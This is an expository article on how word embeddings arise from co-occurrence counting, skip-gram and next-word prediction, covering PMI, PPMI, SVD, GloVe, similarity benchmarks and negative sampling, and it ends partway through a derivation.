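# What word embeddings encode when trained by next-word prediction, nearby-word prediction or co-occurrence counting

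## What are word embeddings, and how can three different objectives produce them?

A word embedding, or word vector, is a list of numbers that represents a word. A program learns the numbers from ordinary text, without a dictionary or hand-written labels. The idea has roots in the linguistics, psychology and document-search research of the 1950s and 1960s. Language models still begin by replacing each token (a word or part of a word) in their input with its embedding. The embedding of *bank* is the same whether the sentence is about rivers or money, but the model then computes further vectors that change with the sentence.

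There are three main ways to get these numbers from text. The oldest is to count which words occur near each other. The other two train a model to guess either the next word from the words so far or a nearby word from a single word. Hill, Cho and colleagues (2014) set out this division in *Not All Neural Embeddings are Born Equal*, a study of vectors from translation systems, and noted that little was understood about how a model's design affects what its vectors contain. The objective is the quantity that training pushes up or down. Counting alone optimises nothing, so it has an objective only when someone compresses the table of counts into shorter vectors.

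### Words as points in space

The easiest word vector to understand is a row of counts. Pick some words to serve as columns, go through a large body of text, and record how often each column word turns up within a few positions of the word of interest. That span of positions is the context window. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook, give these counts from Wikipedia:

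| | pie | data | computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 442 | 8 | 2 |
| digital | 5 | 1,683 | 1,670 |
| information | 5 | 3,982 | 3,325 |

Each row is a point in a three-dimensional space. A realistic table has 10,000 to 50,000 columns, and most of its cells are zero.

To compare two words, one could multiply their rows entry by entry and add up the results, which gives the dot product. The trouble is that frequent words have bigger counts everywhere, so they get high dot products with almost anything. Cosine similarity removes this by dividing by the length of each vector:

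$$\cos(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Counts are never negative, so the cosine between two rows of counts is always between 0 and 1. In the table above, *information* has a cosine of 0.996 with *digital* and 0.018 with *cherry*. Its counts in the data and computer columns are about twice those of *digital*, but this barely affects their cosine because cosine doesn't depend on the vectors' lengths.

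Classic trained word vectors have 50 to 1,000 entries, few or none of which are zero, and a single entry usually has no evident meaning. Researchers still compare them by cosine similarity.

### The distributional hypothesis

According to the distributional hypothesis, words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings, so counts of a word's neighbours can carry information about its meaning. The linguists Martin Joos, Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth proposed this idea in the 1950s. Harris observed that *oculist* and *eye-doctor* occur in almost the same surroundings, and suggested that the difference in meaning between two words roughly matches the difference in their environments. O'Connor (2025) still teaches from Firth's famous version, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps", in *Neural LMs and Word Embeddings*.

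Jurafsky and Martin illustrate the distributional hypothesis with *ongchoi*, a word most English speakers have never seen. Someone who reads that ongchoi is delicious sautéed with garlic, that it goes well over rice and that its leaves come with salty sauces will guess that it is a leafy green, because *spinach* and *chard* appear in similar contexts. To test the hypothesis, Herbert Rubenstein and John Goodenough collected human similarity ratings for 65 word pairs in 1965, and found that words rated as more similar did have more similar contexts.

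All three objectives depend on this regularity in much the same way. A word's vector depends only on the contexts in which the word appears. Two words with interchangeable contexts therefore get nearly the same row of counts, or nearly the same corrections during training, and their vectors end up close together.

This hypothesis has two complications. First, words can be connected through text in two ways. *Wrote* often appears next to *book*, which linguists call first-order co-occurrence. *Wrote* and *said* seldom appear together but have similar neighbours, which is second-order co-occurrence. The hypothesis concerns the second kind, but every method here learns from text that contains both, so both can affect the vectors. Second, antonyms such as *hot* and *cold* fit into the same sentences, so the hypothesis implies that they belong close together, and none of the three objectives obviously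 fixes that.

### What each objective takes from one sentence

With a context window of two words on each side, the three objectives extract the following from the sentence "she drank coffee from a cup."

| Objective | Training items |
|---|---|
| Co-occurrence counting | Add one to the count of each pair: she–drank, she–coffee, drank–coffee, drank–from, coffee–from, coffee–a, from–a, from–cup, a–cup |
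| Nearby-word prediction (skip-gram) | she → drank, coffee; drank → she, coffee, from; coffee → she, drank, from, a; from → drank, coffee, a, cup; a → coffee, from, cup; cup → from, a |
| Next-word prediction | she → drank; she drank → coffee; she drank coffee → from; she drank coffee from → a; she drank coffee from a → cup |

Skip-gram is one of two methods in word2vec, a software package that Tomas Mikolov and colleagues introduced in 2013. The other, CBOW, does the reverse and predicts *coffee* from the average of the vectors for *she*, *drank*, *from* and *a*.

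The first two rows contain the same nine pairs, though skip-gram uses each pair in both directions. Counting adds up the pairs, while skip-gram treats each one as a prediction problem. Since both methods use the same pairs, we have reason to suspect that their vectors will be similar too. However, word2vec picks nearer neighbours more often because it draws a new random window size for each position. Neither row records word order.

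The next-word items do keep the word order, and the text on the left grows as the sentence goes on. In the last item, *coffee* is part of the text used to predict *cup*, although the two words are three positions apart and are never paired in the first two rows. However, a next-word model never predicts a word from the text that follows it.

### How prediction changes the numbers

O'Connor works through the neural language model that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues published in 2003. The model has an input embedding matrix, a table with one row per word. Given the last few words of a text, it looks up their rows and joins them end to end into one long vector. A hidden layer computes a second vector, $\mathbf{h}$, by taking weighted sums of the numbers in the first and applying a nonlinear function to each sum. Finally, the model scores every word in the vocabulary by taking the dot product of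 $\mathbf{h}$ with that word's row in a second table, the output embedding matrix, and adding a constant for that word.

Scores are not yet probabilities. The softmax function makes them positive and scales them to add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Suppose the vocabulary had only three words, and after "she drank" the scores were 2 for *coffee*, 1 for *tea* and 0 for *gravel*. Softmax turns these into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next. If that word is *coffee*, the loss is about 0.4, and if it is *gravel*, the loss is about 2.4.

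The gradient of the loss shows how the loss would change if each adjustable number in the model rose slightly. Training moves each number a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this with the next batch of text. The embeddings are among these numbers, so they improve as the model learns to guess words. In this example, one step would pull the output vector of *coffee* towards $\mathbf{h}$ and push those of *tea* and *gravel* away.

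Skip-gram leaves out the hidden layer and scores a neighbour by the dot product of the middle word's input vector with the neighbour's output vector. A softmax over the whole vocabulary takes a lot of computation, so word2vec commonly uses negative sampling instead, which trains the vectors to distinguish real pairs from random ones.

Prediction methods typically hold two vectors for each word, one for when the word is the input and one for when it is the word being predicted. After training skip-gram, people often keep only the input vectors, though some add the two together. Modern language models are transformers, networks that pass text through many layers, and they also use word vectors at the input and the output. The *Transformers* chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook explains that designers often use a single matrix for both, a practice called weight tying. Training then has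 to find vectors that work tolerably well in both roles. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model from 2024, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and vectors of 16,384 entries, so each matrix holds about two billion numbers.

### Four choices that are easy to confuse

Claims of the form "next-word prediction produces vectors with property X" often run together four separate decisions:

- The objective is what training rewards: matching a table of counts, predicting a neighbour or predicting the next word.
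- The definition of context is which words count as evidence. With a window of three instead of two, *coffee* and *cup* in the sentence above become a training pair, and the objective has not changed at all.
- The architecture is the computation between the word vectors and the prediction. Bengio's small network and a transformer with 126 layers can share the next-word objective.
- The matrix read out is the table from which a researcher takes the vectors afterwards. One trained model can supply input vectors, output vectors or their sum, and these need not have the same neighbours.

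In practice these tend to change together. In the translation study, Hill and colleagues compared skip-gram vectors with vectors from an older neural language model by Ronan Collobert and Jason Weston. The skip-gram model used unordered neighbours, had no hidden layer and trained on the English half of a 300-million-word bilingual corpus. The Collobert–Weston model took words in order, had a nonlinear network and trained for months on a billion words. If one set of vectors does better on a test, the objective is only one of several possible reasons.

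### Tests of what a vector contains

The most common test compares cosines with human ratings of word pairs. Researchers rank the pairs by cosine and by rating, then report Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated.

Human ratings of word pairs depend on whether the raters thought they were judging similarity or relatedness. *Coffee* and *tea* are similar because they are the same kind of thing, while *coffee* and *cup* are related but not similar. WordSim-353, a list of 353 pairs, is named for similarity, but its raters used a scale whose top was defined as "very closely related" and had instructions to treat antonyms as similar. As a result, *coffee* and *cup* score higher than *car* and *train*. MEN, a list of 3,000 pairs, explicitly measures relatedness.

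Hill, Reichart and Korhonen (2014), in *SimLex-999*, built a list of 999 word pairs rated for similarity alone. Before rating the pairs, 500 native English speakers saw examples such as *alligator* and *crocodile* (similar) and *car* and *crash* (merely related). Of the pairs, 900 came from an experiment in which people had named one word on seeing the other, so many are strongly associated whether or not they are alike. *Attention* and *awareness* were rated 8.73 out of 10, and *smart* and *dumb* were rated 0.60. To check that the instructions made the difference, the researchers had 100 more people rate the WordSim-353 pairs under the SimLex rules, and the average rating fell from 5.91 to 4.07. Individual SimLex-999 raters correlated with one another at 0.67, while the best word vectors tested correlated with the ratings at only 0.41.

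The lists measure different things, so the choice of list can decide which vectors look better. In the translation study, vectors from GloVe, a method that fits word vectors to co-occurrence counts, scored higher than those from one translation model on MEN (0.71 against 0.63) but lower on SimLex-999 (0.32 against 0.52).

The TOEFL synonym test uses 80 multiple-choice questions from an English exam, such as whether *levied* is closest in meaning to *imposed*, *believed*, *requested* or *correlated*. The model's answer is the option whose embedding has the highest cosine with that of the question word. This tests synonymy fairly directly, but it doesn't measure how well the embeddings capture moderate similarity, and with only 80 questions, each answer changes the score by 1.25 percentage points.

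Analogy questions test whether pairs of words with the same relation also have the same difference between their vectors. To complete "*man* is to *king* as *woman* is to …", one computes king − man + woman and looks for the nearest word, which should be *queen*. The method works well for frequent words and for some relations, such as countries and their capitals or verbs and their past tenses, but worse for others. The nearest word is usually one of the three in the question or a variant of it, so the standard procedure improves the results by excluding those words before picking an answer.

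A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a property, such as whether a word is a noun, from the vector alone. It measures how easy the property is to decode, and it can find information that has little effect on the cosine. Belinkov (2021) reviews the method and its weaknesses in *Probing Classifiers*. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) warns that a large enough probe may learn the task by itself, in which case its success reveals little about the vectors.

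Finally, one can use the vectors in a system for a task such as sorting texts by topic or sentiment, and see whether the system improves. Jurafsky and Martin consider this the most important kind of evaluation. Its results do not always agree with the similarity ratings. Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2016), in *Problems With Evaluation of Word Embeddings Using Word Similarity Tasks*, cite two studies that found no strong correlation between similarity ratings and performance on such tasks, and *Just Rank* (2022) reports the same problem. Different tasks also rank the same sets of vectors differently, as one would expect if the sets hold different kinds of information.

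### Why a low score does not prove absence

Cosine similarity combines every entry of two vectors into one number, so it can hide a difference confined to a few entries. Suppose the vectors for *hot* and *cold* have 300 entries, all +1 or −1, and differ only in three that mark which end of a scale a word belongs to. Their cosine is 0.98, so someone using similarity alone would conclude that the vectors don't distinguish opposites. A probe that read those three entries would separate the two words perfectly.

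A similar pattern appears in real vectors. In the translation study, the Collobert–Weston vectors came last on both SimLex-999 (0.28) and TOEFL (64%). But when Hill and colleagues trained a classifier to tell synonyms from antonyms, it got 75% right with those vectors, against 69% with skip-gram and 72% with GloVe. These gaps are small for a set of 500 pairs, so the ranking is weak evidence. Still, the Collobert–Weston vectors, which did worst by cosine, were not behind once a classifier could choose which directions to use.

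Word frequency also affects how vectors score on word similarity tests. Faruqui and colleagues report a finding that a word's nearest neighbours tend to have a similar frequency to its own. The 1,000 nearest neighbours of the tenth most common word have an average frequency rank of about 1,500, and those of the ten-thousandth most common word about 4,800. Vectors that place words of similar frequency too close together score lower, even if they also contain the right information about meaning. Words with several senses cause a different problem. In WordSim-353, *bank* and *money* have a similarity rating of 8.5, so a vector for *bank* that leans towards the riverbank sense scores badly, even though it may accurately reflect the training text.

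Some low scores are noise. The ten rating lists that Faruqui and colleagues survey average only about 780 word pairs. Word2vec also starts from random numbers, so it can produce different vectors each time it is trained on the same text. When researchers later applied significance tests, they found that the improvements earlier papers had reported on the small lists were not significant.

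## What does counting co-occurrences put into a word vector?

Count-based methods build word vectors in five steps. Researchers choose what counts as a context, fill a table with co-occurrence counts, reweight the counts, compress the table and take each word's row as its vector. No step involves predicting a word, so one can trace a single count from the text to the finished vector. Some researchers skip compression and use the long reweighted rows as vectors.

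### Documents or neighbouring words

The columns of the table can be documents or words, and latent semantic analysis (LSA) uses documents. Deerwester, Dumais and colleagues introduced LSA in 1990, in *Indexing by Latent Semantic Analysis*, to improve document search. Two people choose the same keyword for a well-known object less than 20% of the time, so a search for "information look-up" can easily miss a relevant document whose author wrote "retrieval" instead.

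In an LSA table, words have similar rows if they occur in the same documents, so the vectors mostly capture topics. *An Introduction to Latent Semantic Analysis* (Landauer, Foltz and Laham, 1998) reports that in vectors built from an encyclopedia, *physician*, *patient* and *bedside* all had cosines above 0.5 with one another. A physician is not much like a bedside, but articles about medicine mention both. *Physician* was also slightly closer to *nurse* (0.47) than to *doctor* (0.41). In a sample of word pairs from a dictionary of synonyms and antonyms, both kinds of pair had cosines of about 0.18, more than 12 times the figure for unrelated words. The cosines could show that two words belonged to the same subject, but they gave little indication of whether the words had the same or opposite meanings.

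A word-by-word table has a column for each context word. Two words can have similar rows without ever appearing in the same document, as long as they have the same neighbours. *Extracting Semantic Representations from Word Co-occurrence Statistics* (Bullinaria and Levy, 2007) describes an early example by Finch and Chater, who counted how often the 150 most frequent words appeared within two positions of each of the 1,000 most frequent words in 40 million words of Usenet posts. Most of those 150 were grammatical words like *the* and *of*. Clustering the rows produced groups that closely matched the standard grammatical categories. So counting can produce vectors that mainly encode topic or mainly encode grammar, depending on the columns.

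### Filling the table

Suppose a text has 2,500 words and the window is two words on each side. Every word has four neighbours, so there are 10,000 pairs of a word and a neighbour if we ignore the ends of the text. *Coffee* occurs 25 times, so it has 100 pairs, and *cup* occurs 50 times, so it has 200.

*Cup* falls inside *coffee*'s window 20 times, 12 times in "coffee cup" and 8 times in "cup of coffee". With an ordinary window, the two phrases are counted together, so the cell in the *coffee* row and *cup* column contains 20, as does the cell in the *cup* row and *coffee* column.

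Whether 20 is a lot depends on how common the words are. *Cup* makes up 2% of all neighbours in the text, so we would expect it to be 2 of *coffee*'s 100 neighbours by chance. The actual count of 20 is ten times that.

Raw counts don't account for how often words would co-occur by chance. Suppose that *the* occurs 150 times in the text and *mug* 10 times, and that each falls inside *coffee*'s window 6 times. Both cells contain 6, but the number expected by chance is 6 for *the* and only 0.4 for *mug*. The count for *the* is therefore uninformative, while the count for *mug* is strong evidence that *coffee* and *mug* go together.

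Cosine similarity corrects only for how common the row's own word is, not for how common the column words are, so it doesn't solve this problem. In a large corpus, the columns for words like *the* and *and* contain by far the biggest numbers, and they dominate the cosine. The counts in a reasonably large corpus can span eight or nine orders of magnitude (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014, *GloVe*). Raw rows therefore mostly encode frequency, plus each word's tendency to appear near a few grammatical words.

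### What PMI corrects, and what it overrates

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares the observed count with the count that chance predicts. If $N_{wc}$ is the number of times word $w$ occurs with context word $c$, $N_w$ and $N_c$ are the total pairs for each, and $N$ is the total for the whole table, then

$$\text{PMI}(w,c) = \ln\frac{P(w,c)}{P(w)\,P(c)} = \ln\frac{N_{wc}\,N}{N_w N_c}$$

For *coffee* and *cup*, the PMI is ln(20 × 10,000 / (100 × 200)) = ln 10, or about 2.30. It is ln 1 = 0 for *coffee* and *the*, and ln 15, or about 2.71, for *coffee* and *mug*. A negative PMI means that two words occur together less often than they would by chance.

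After this step, two rows look alike if the same words are unusually common around both. *From Frequency to Meaning* (2010), a survey of count-based methods, gives the example of *mouse* and *rat*. Both appear near *have* and *like*, but so do most nouns. Their appearing near *dissect* and *exterminate* is better evidence that they are similar. LSA instead takes the logarithm of each count plus one, then divides by a measure of how evenly the word is spread across documents, which also gives less weight to words found everywhere.

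PMI gives very high values to rare words. Suppose *Trieste* occurs once in the text, next to *coffee*. It has four pairs, and we would expect 0.04 of them to be with *coffee* by chance. The PMI is ln(1/0.04) = ln 25, or about 3.22, so a single coincidence gives a higher PMI than the 20 co-occurrences of *coffee* and *cup*. Two words that only ever occur together have a PMI of −ln *P*(*w*), which grows as the words get rarer.

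There are several remedies. One can drop rare words from the table altogether, or add a constant to every count, which pulls the values for small counts towards zero much more than those for large counts. The survey also gives a discount due to Pantel and Lin, which multiplies PMI by

$$\frac{N_{wc}}{N_{wc}+1}\cdot\frac{\min(N_w,N_c)}{\min(N_w,N_c)+1}$$

For *coffee* and *Trieste*, the discount factor is 1/2 × 4/5 = 0.4, which lowers the value from 3.22 to 1.29. For *coffee* and *cup*, the factor is 0.94, so the value only falls to 2.17. *Cup* now ranks above *Trieste*, which looks sensible.

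### What PPMI discards

Most pairs of words never occur together, even in a large corpus. Salle and Villavicencio (2022), in *Understanding the Effects of Negative (and Positive) Pointwise Mutual Information*, built a co-occurrence table for about 300,000 words from 3.8 billion words of Wikipedia. Only 0.93% of the cells had a count above zero, and PMI is minus infinity in the rest.

Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, point out that it is inconsistent to put a zero only in the cells for pairs that never occur together. Two common words that occur together once get a negative value, while two equally common words that never occur together get zero, although the evidence against an association is stronger for the second pair. Positive PMI (PPMI) avoids this by replacing every negative value with zero as well. In the Wikipedia table, this affects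 about 22% of the pairs that did occur.

Levy and Goldberg give an intuitive reason for throwing the negative values away. People easily think of *snow* as going with *Canada*, but would struggle to list words that don't go with *Canada*, such as *desert*. Perceived similarity may therefore depend more on contexts that two words share than on contexts they both avoid. Bullinaria and Levy also found that PPMI beat a wide range of other weightings on tests of word meaning.

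However, Levy and Goldberg mention an exception in a footnote. All verbs have a strong negative association with a preceding determiner, since almost nobody writes "the drank". Past-tense verbs also rarely follow modals such as *can* or forms of *be*. This suggests that PPMI deletes information about grammar.

Salle and Villavicencio (2019) tested this directly in *Why So Down?*. They used LexVec, a method that fits short vectors to a PMI table, and made it skip either the positive cells or all the others. They compared the resulting vectors with vectors trained on the full table and with random vectors as a baseline. Where the table kept negative values, they raised any value below −2, including negative infinity, to −2.

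| Cells used in training | SimLex-999 | Semantic analogies | Syntactic analogies | Part-of-speech tagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive only | 0.377 | 56.1% | 50.3% | 92.2% |
| Zero and negative only | 0.164 | 3.6% | 7.1% | 89.6% |
| All, with negatives set to zero (PPMI) | 0.363 | 80.3% | 62.2% | 92.5% |
| All, with negatives down to −2 | 0.355 | 80.3% | 65.1% | 92.6% |
| None (random vectors) | −0.018 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 55.2% |

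The vectors without positive cells did poorly on all tasks involving meaning, but nearly as well as the others on part-of-speech tagging. They also did as well as the others when a classifier had to recover facts about a sentence's grammatical structure from the average of its word vectors. Salle and Villavicencio conclude that a word can also be known by the words it tends not to appear near.

The footnote is right that negative associations carry grammatical information, but the positive ones evidently carry most of it too, so PPMI loses little by dropping the negatives. Its tagging score is within 0.1 points of the version that keeps them, and its largest loss in the table is about three points, on syntactic analogies such as *dance* : *dancing*. Vectors without positive cells score 7.1% on those analogies, which also shows that "syntactic information" is a loose term here, because the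 tagger, like a probe, can use information that barely affects the cosines on which analogies depend.

The zeros in the PPMI table are useful too. Adding them to the positive cells in training raised the score on semantic analogies from 56.1% to 80.3%, and the correlation with human ratings on a test of rare words from 0.352 to 0.459. So it helps to include pairs of words that do not go together, even when the table doesn't record how negative their association is.

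The result doesn't seem to depend on recording word order. The 2019 experiment did record it, with separate columns for each position, so that "*the*, immediately before" was a context of its own, and Levy and Goldberg's examples all concern what comes before a verb. But in the 2022 study Salle and Villavicencio used unordered windows of up to five words and came to the same conclusion. They also found similar effects of negative information in skip-gram, GloVe and SVD vectors.

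### What truncation keeps

The usual way to compress the table is singular value decomposition (SVD), which rewrites a table $M$ as a sum of simple patterns:

$$M = U\Sigma V^{\top} = \sum_k \sigma_k\, \mathbf{u}_k \mathbf{v}_k^{\top}$$

Each pattern gives every row a weight (in $\mathbf{u}_k$) and every column a weight (in $\mathbf{v}_k$). It adds to each cell the product of the cell's row weight, its column weight and the pattern's strength $\sigma_k$. Truncation keeps only the $d$ strongest patterns. No other table made from $d$ such patterns has a smaller total squared difference from the original.

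A word's vector is its row of $U_d\Sigma_d$, which has one number for each pattern kept. The dot product of two of these short rows equals the dot product of the corresponding long rows in the simplified table, so the short rows can replace the long ones. Levy and Goldberg recommend multiplying $U_d$ by the square roots of the strengths instead, which makes the strongest patterns less dominant. They say this works much better on tests of meaning, although they know of no theoretical reason for it.

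Landauer and colleagues demonstrate truncation on the titles of nine technical memos, five about human–computer interaction and four about the mathematics of graphs. The table has 12 words as rows and the nine titles as columns. *Human* and *user* never appear in the same title, so the cosine between their rows is zero. But each word appears with *interface*, *computer*, *system* and *EPS* (the name of a system).

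Landauer and colleagues keep two patterns. The first has large weights for *system*, *user* and *EPS* and almost none for the graph words, while the second has large weights for *graph*, *trees* and *minors*. Together they account for about 57% of the sum of the table's squared entries. With only these two patterns, the cosine of *human* and *user* is about 0.89. The cosine of *human* and *minors*, which also never share a title, falls from zero to about −0.3.

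Individual cells change too. The title "Graph minors: A survey" doesn't contain *trees*, but the simplified table has 0.66 in that cell because *trees* tends to appear in titles about graphs. The entry for *survey*, which is in the title, drops from 1 to 0.42 because the only other title containing it is about computers. Truncation moves entries toward the values that the table's broad patterns suggest. It would probably shrink the link between *coffee* and *Trieste* for the same reason, which partly makes up for PMI's weakness with rare words, but it would also shrink links that reflect true but isolated facts.

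The memo example is an easy case for LSA because it has two unrelated subjects and keeps exactly two patterns. In a better test, LSA was trained on 30,473 encyclopedia articles and answered TOEFL synonym questions. With about 300 patterns, it scored 52.7% after a correction that puts random guessing at zero. It scored 13.5% with two or three patterns and 15.8% with no reduction. Choosing the option that shared the most paragraphs with the question word scored 11%.

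Compression more than tripled the score partly because the columns were passages of text. Writers often use only one of two synonyms in a passage, so the synonyms' rows can have little in common until SVD connects them through the words around them. A word-by-word table makes this kind of connection before SVD, because *coffee* and *tea* can both have large values in the *cup* column without ever occurring together. Truncation still helps there by linking words whose neighbours are similar but not identical, such as a word that often appears near *cup* and one that often appears near *mug*.

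### How GloVe fits the counts

Plain SVD weights every cell equally, which is a problem because empty cells make up 75–95% of a typical table and a count of 1 is much less reliable than a count of 1,000. GloVe addresses both issues by giving cells different weights, and it uses the logarithms of the raw counts instead of PMI.

Pennington and colleagues compare how often other words appear near *ice* and near *steam* in a corpus of 6 billion words. *Solid* is 8.9 times as likely to appear near *ice* as near *steam*, and for *gas* the ratio is 0.085. The ratio is 1.36 for *water*, which is related to both, and 0.96 for *fashion*, which is related to neither. The ratios therefore identify the context words that distinguish *ice* from *steam*, unlike the separate probabilities, which are high for *water* near both.

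They want the difference between two word vectors to reproduce these ratios. Let $\mathbf{w}_i$ be the vector for word $i$ and $\tilde{\mathbf{w}}_k$ a second kind of vector for context word $k$. The requirement is

$$(\mathbf{w}_i - \mathbf{w}_j)\cdot\tilde{\mathbf{w}}_k = \ln\frac{P(k\mid i)}{P(k\mid j)}$$

The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, so this holds if every word satisfies $\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\tilde{\mathbf{w}}_k = \ln P(k\mid i)$, which is equal to $\ln N_{ik} - \ln N_i$. The term $\ln N_i$ is the same for every context word, so a single learned number $b_i$, called a bias, can take its place. In a word-by-word table either word could be the context of the other, so Pennington and colleagues add a matching bias $\tilde b_k$ for the context word:

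$$\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\tilde{\mathbf{w}}_k + b_i + \tilde b_k = \ln N_{ik}$$

Vectors of a few hundred numbers cannot satisfy this for every pair at once. GloVe therefore adjusts the vectors and biases to minimise a weighted sum of squared errors:

$$J = \sum_{i,k} f(N_{ik})\left(\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\tilde{\mathbf{w}}_k + b_i + \tilde b_k - \ln N_{ik}\right)^2$$

The weight $f(x)$ is $(x/100)^{3/4}$ for a count $x$ below 100 and 1 otherwise. A pair that occurs once has a weight of about 0.03, and *coffee* and *cup*, with a count of 20, have a weight of 0.30. Pennington and colleagues chose the power 3/4 because it worked slightly better than a power of 1. Empty cells have a weight of zero, so training never has to take the logarithm of zero, which is undefined.

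PMI doesn't appear in this formula, but it is not far away. Newell, Kenyon-Dean and Cheung (2019), in *Deconstructing and reconstructing word embedding algorithms*, split the logarithm of a count into three parts:

$$\ln N_{ik} = \ln\frac{N_i}{\sqrt{N}} + \ln\frac{N_k}{\sqrt{N}} + \text{PMI}(i,k)$$

For *coffee* and *cup*, $\sqrt{N}$ is 100, so the parts are ln 1 = 0, ln 2 ≈ 0.69 and ln 10 ≈ 2.30. They add up to ln 20, or about 3.00. The first two parts each depend on the frequency of one word, so a bias can represent each one. If the biases learn these values, the dot product has to represent the PMI.

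The log count can be split between the biases and the dot product in more than one way. *Correspondence Analysis and PMI-Based Word Embeddings* (2024) uses biases of $\ln N_i$ and $\ln N_k$ instead. In our example these are ln 100 and ln 200, which leaves −6.91 for the dot product, or PMI minus ln 10,000. This shift is harmless because it is the same for every pair. *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* (2026) proves that, without a limit on the length of the vectors, GloVe can fit every observed count exactly, and that the biases can account for the word frequencies, leaving PMI for the dot product.

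But the objective does not force the biases to absorb frequency, so some of it could remain in the vectors. Shi and Liu (2014), in *Linking GloVe with word2vec*, trained GloVe on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia and found that after 50 passes the biases correlated well with the logarithm of word frequency. They concluded that GloVe's dot products move towards PMI minus a constant, which is also the target of skip-gram with negative sampling. Newell and colleagues likewise found that the learned biases were very close to the values in their formula.

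However, *To Know by the Company Words Keep* (2022) cites a published comparison in which GloVe's biases rise slightly faster than the logarithm of word frequency. If so, the biases subtract too much for common words, and the dot products for those words are below the true PMI. This estimate is rough because it comes from the trend in a plot with logarithmic scales, but it suggests that GloVe's vectors still contain some information about frequency.

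Unlike PPMI, GloVe also keeps the negative PMI of pairs that occur less often than chance predicts, as long as they occur at least once. But it never trains on pairs that don't occur, so nothing directly stops it from giving *the* and *drank* a high dot product if they never occur together in the corpus.

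## Does predicting nearby words encode anything that counting does not?

Skip-gram learns from the same pairs of neighbouring words that fill a co-occurrence table. In theory it also encodes almost the same information, because in its most popular form the ideal dot product of a word's vector and a neighbour's vector is the pair's pointwise mutual information (PMI) minus a constant. But a large comparison in 2014 found that embeddings trained by prediction did better than count-based ones on nearly every test, and researchers took another year to work out how much of that lead came from prediction itself.

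### What skip-gram maximises

Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, train skip-gram to give high probability to the neighbours of each word. For a text of $T$ words and a window of $m$ words on each side, training maximises

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\;\sum_{-m\le j\le m,\; j\neq 0}\ln p(w_{t+j}\mid w_t)$$

The probability of a neighbour $c$ given the middle word $w$ is a softmax over dot products:

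$$p(c\mid w)=\frac{e^{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{c}}}{\sum_{c'}e^{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{c}'}}$$

Here $\mathbf{w}$ is the input vector of the middle word, and $\mathbf{c}$ is the output vector of the neighbour, also called its context vector.

The text affects this objective only through its co-occurrence counts. In the 2,500-word text of the previous section, *coffee* and *cup* co-occur 20 times, so the term ln *p*(*cup* | *coffee*) appears 20 times in the sum, regardless of where in the text the words co-occur. *Neural Embedding Allocation* (Keya, Papanikolaou and Foulds, 2019) shows that training skip-gram in this way fits the predicted probability for every pair to the observed proportion $N_{wc}/N_w$. For *cup* given *coffee*, this proportion is 20/100, or 0.2. If the vectors have as many entries as the vocabulary has words, the predicted probabilities can match every proportion exactly.

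Skip-gram's ideal vectors depend only on a text's co-occurrence table, so skip-gram cannot learn anything about the text that isn't in the table. But when it compresses the table into a few hundred numbers per word, it can keep different information than a count method does.

### Negative sampling

The softmax is expensive because its denominator has a term for every word in the vocabulary, which can mean anything from 100,000 to 10 million terms for a single training pair. Mikolov and colleagues replaced it with an easier task. For each real pair, the program draws $k$ random words and trains the vectors to tell the real neighbour from the random ones. The model's probability that a pair is real is

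$$\sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{c})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{c}}}$$

and each real pair contributes

$$\ln\sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{c})+\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\sigma(-\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{c}_i)$$

to the objective, where $\mathbf{c}_1$ to $\mathbf{c}_k$ are the context vectors of the random words. Training therefore raises the dot products of real pairs and lowers those of random ones. This is a simplified version of noise-contrastive estimation, an older technique that does approximate the softmax. Mikolov and colleagues were willing to lose that property because they wanted useful vectors, not accurate probabilities. They recommend a $k$ of 5–20 for small datasets and 2–5 for large ones.

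They also made two adjustments that later became important in the dispute with counting. The first is smoothing. The program draws random words in proportion to their frequency raised to the power 3/4, so a word 100 times rarer than another comes up about 1/32 as often instead of 1/100. The second is subsampling, which deletes each occurrence of a word with probability

$$1-\sqrt{\frac{t}{f}}$$

where $f$ is the word's share of the text and $t$ is a threshold, usually about 0.00001. A word that makes up 1% of the text loses about 97% of its occurrences, while words rarer than the threshold keep all of theirs. The reasoning is that the vector for *France* gains a lot from seeing *Paris* nearby but very little from seeing *the*, which occurs near almost every noun.

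For a model trained on a billion words of news with five random words per pair, subsampling cut training time from 38 minutes to 14. Accuracy rose from 54% to 58% on semantic analogies but fell from 63% to 61% on syntactic ones.

### How PMI comes out of negative sampling

In their 2014 paper, Levy and Goldberg derive PMI, which does not appear in the objective, by working out which dot products would maximise the objective over the whole text. For simplicity, they assume that the program draws random words in proportion to their ordinary frequency.

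Take *coffee*, with $k$ = 5. It has 100 pairs, so the program draws 500 random words for it. *Cup* accounts for 2% of all neighbours in the text, so about 10 of those 500 will be *cup*. Over one pass through the text, then, training treats *coffee*–*cup* as a real pair 20 times and as a random pair about 10 times. In general, a pair appears $N_{wc}$ times as real and about $kN_wN_c/N$ times as random. If we write $x$ for the dot product $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{c}$, the part of the objective that concerns this pair is

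$$\ell(x)=N_{wc}\ln\sigma(x)+k\,\frac{N_wN_c}{N}\ln\sigma(-x)$$

Now suppose the vectors are long enough for every dot product to take any value independently of the others. Each pair then has its own separate maximum, at the point where the derivative is zero. The derivative of $\ln\sigma(x)$ is $\sigma(-x)$, so

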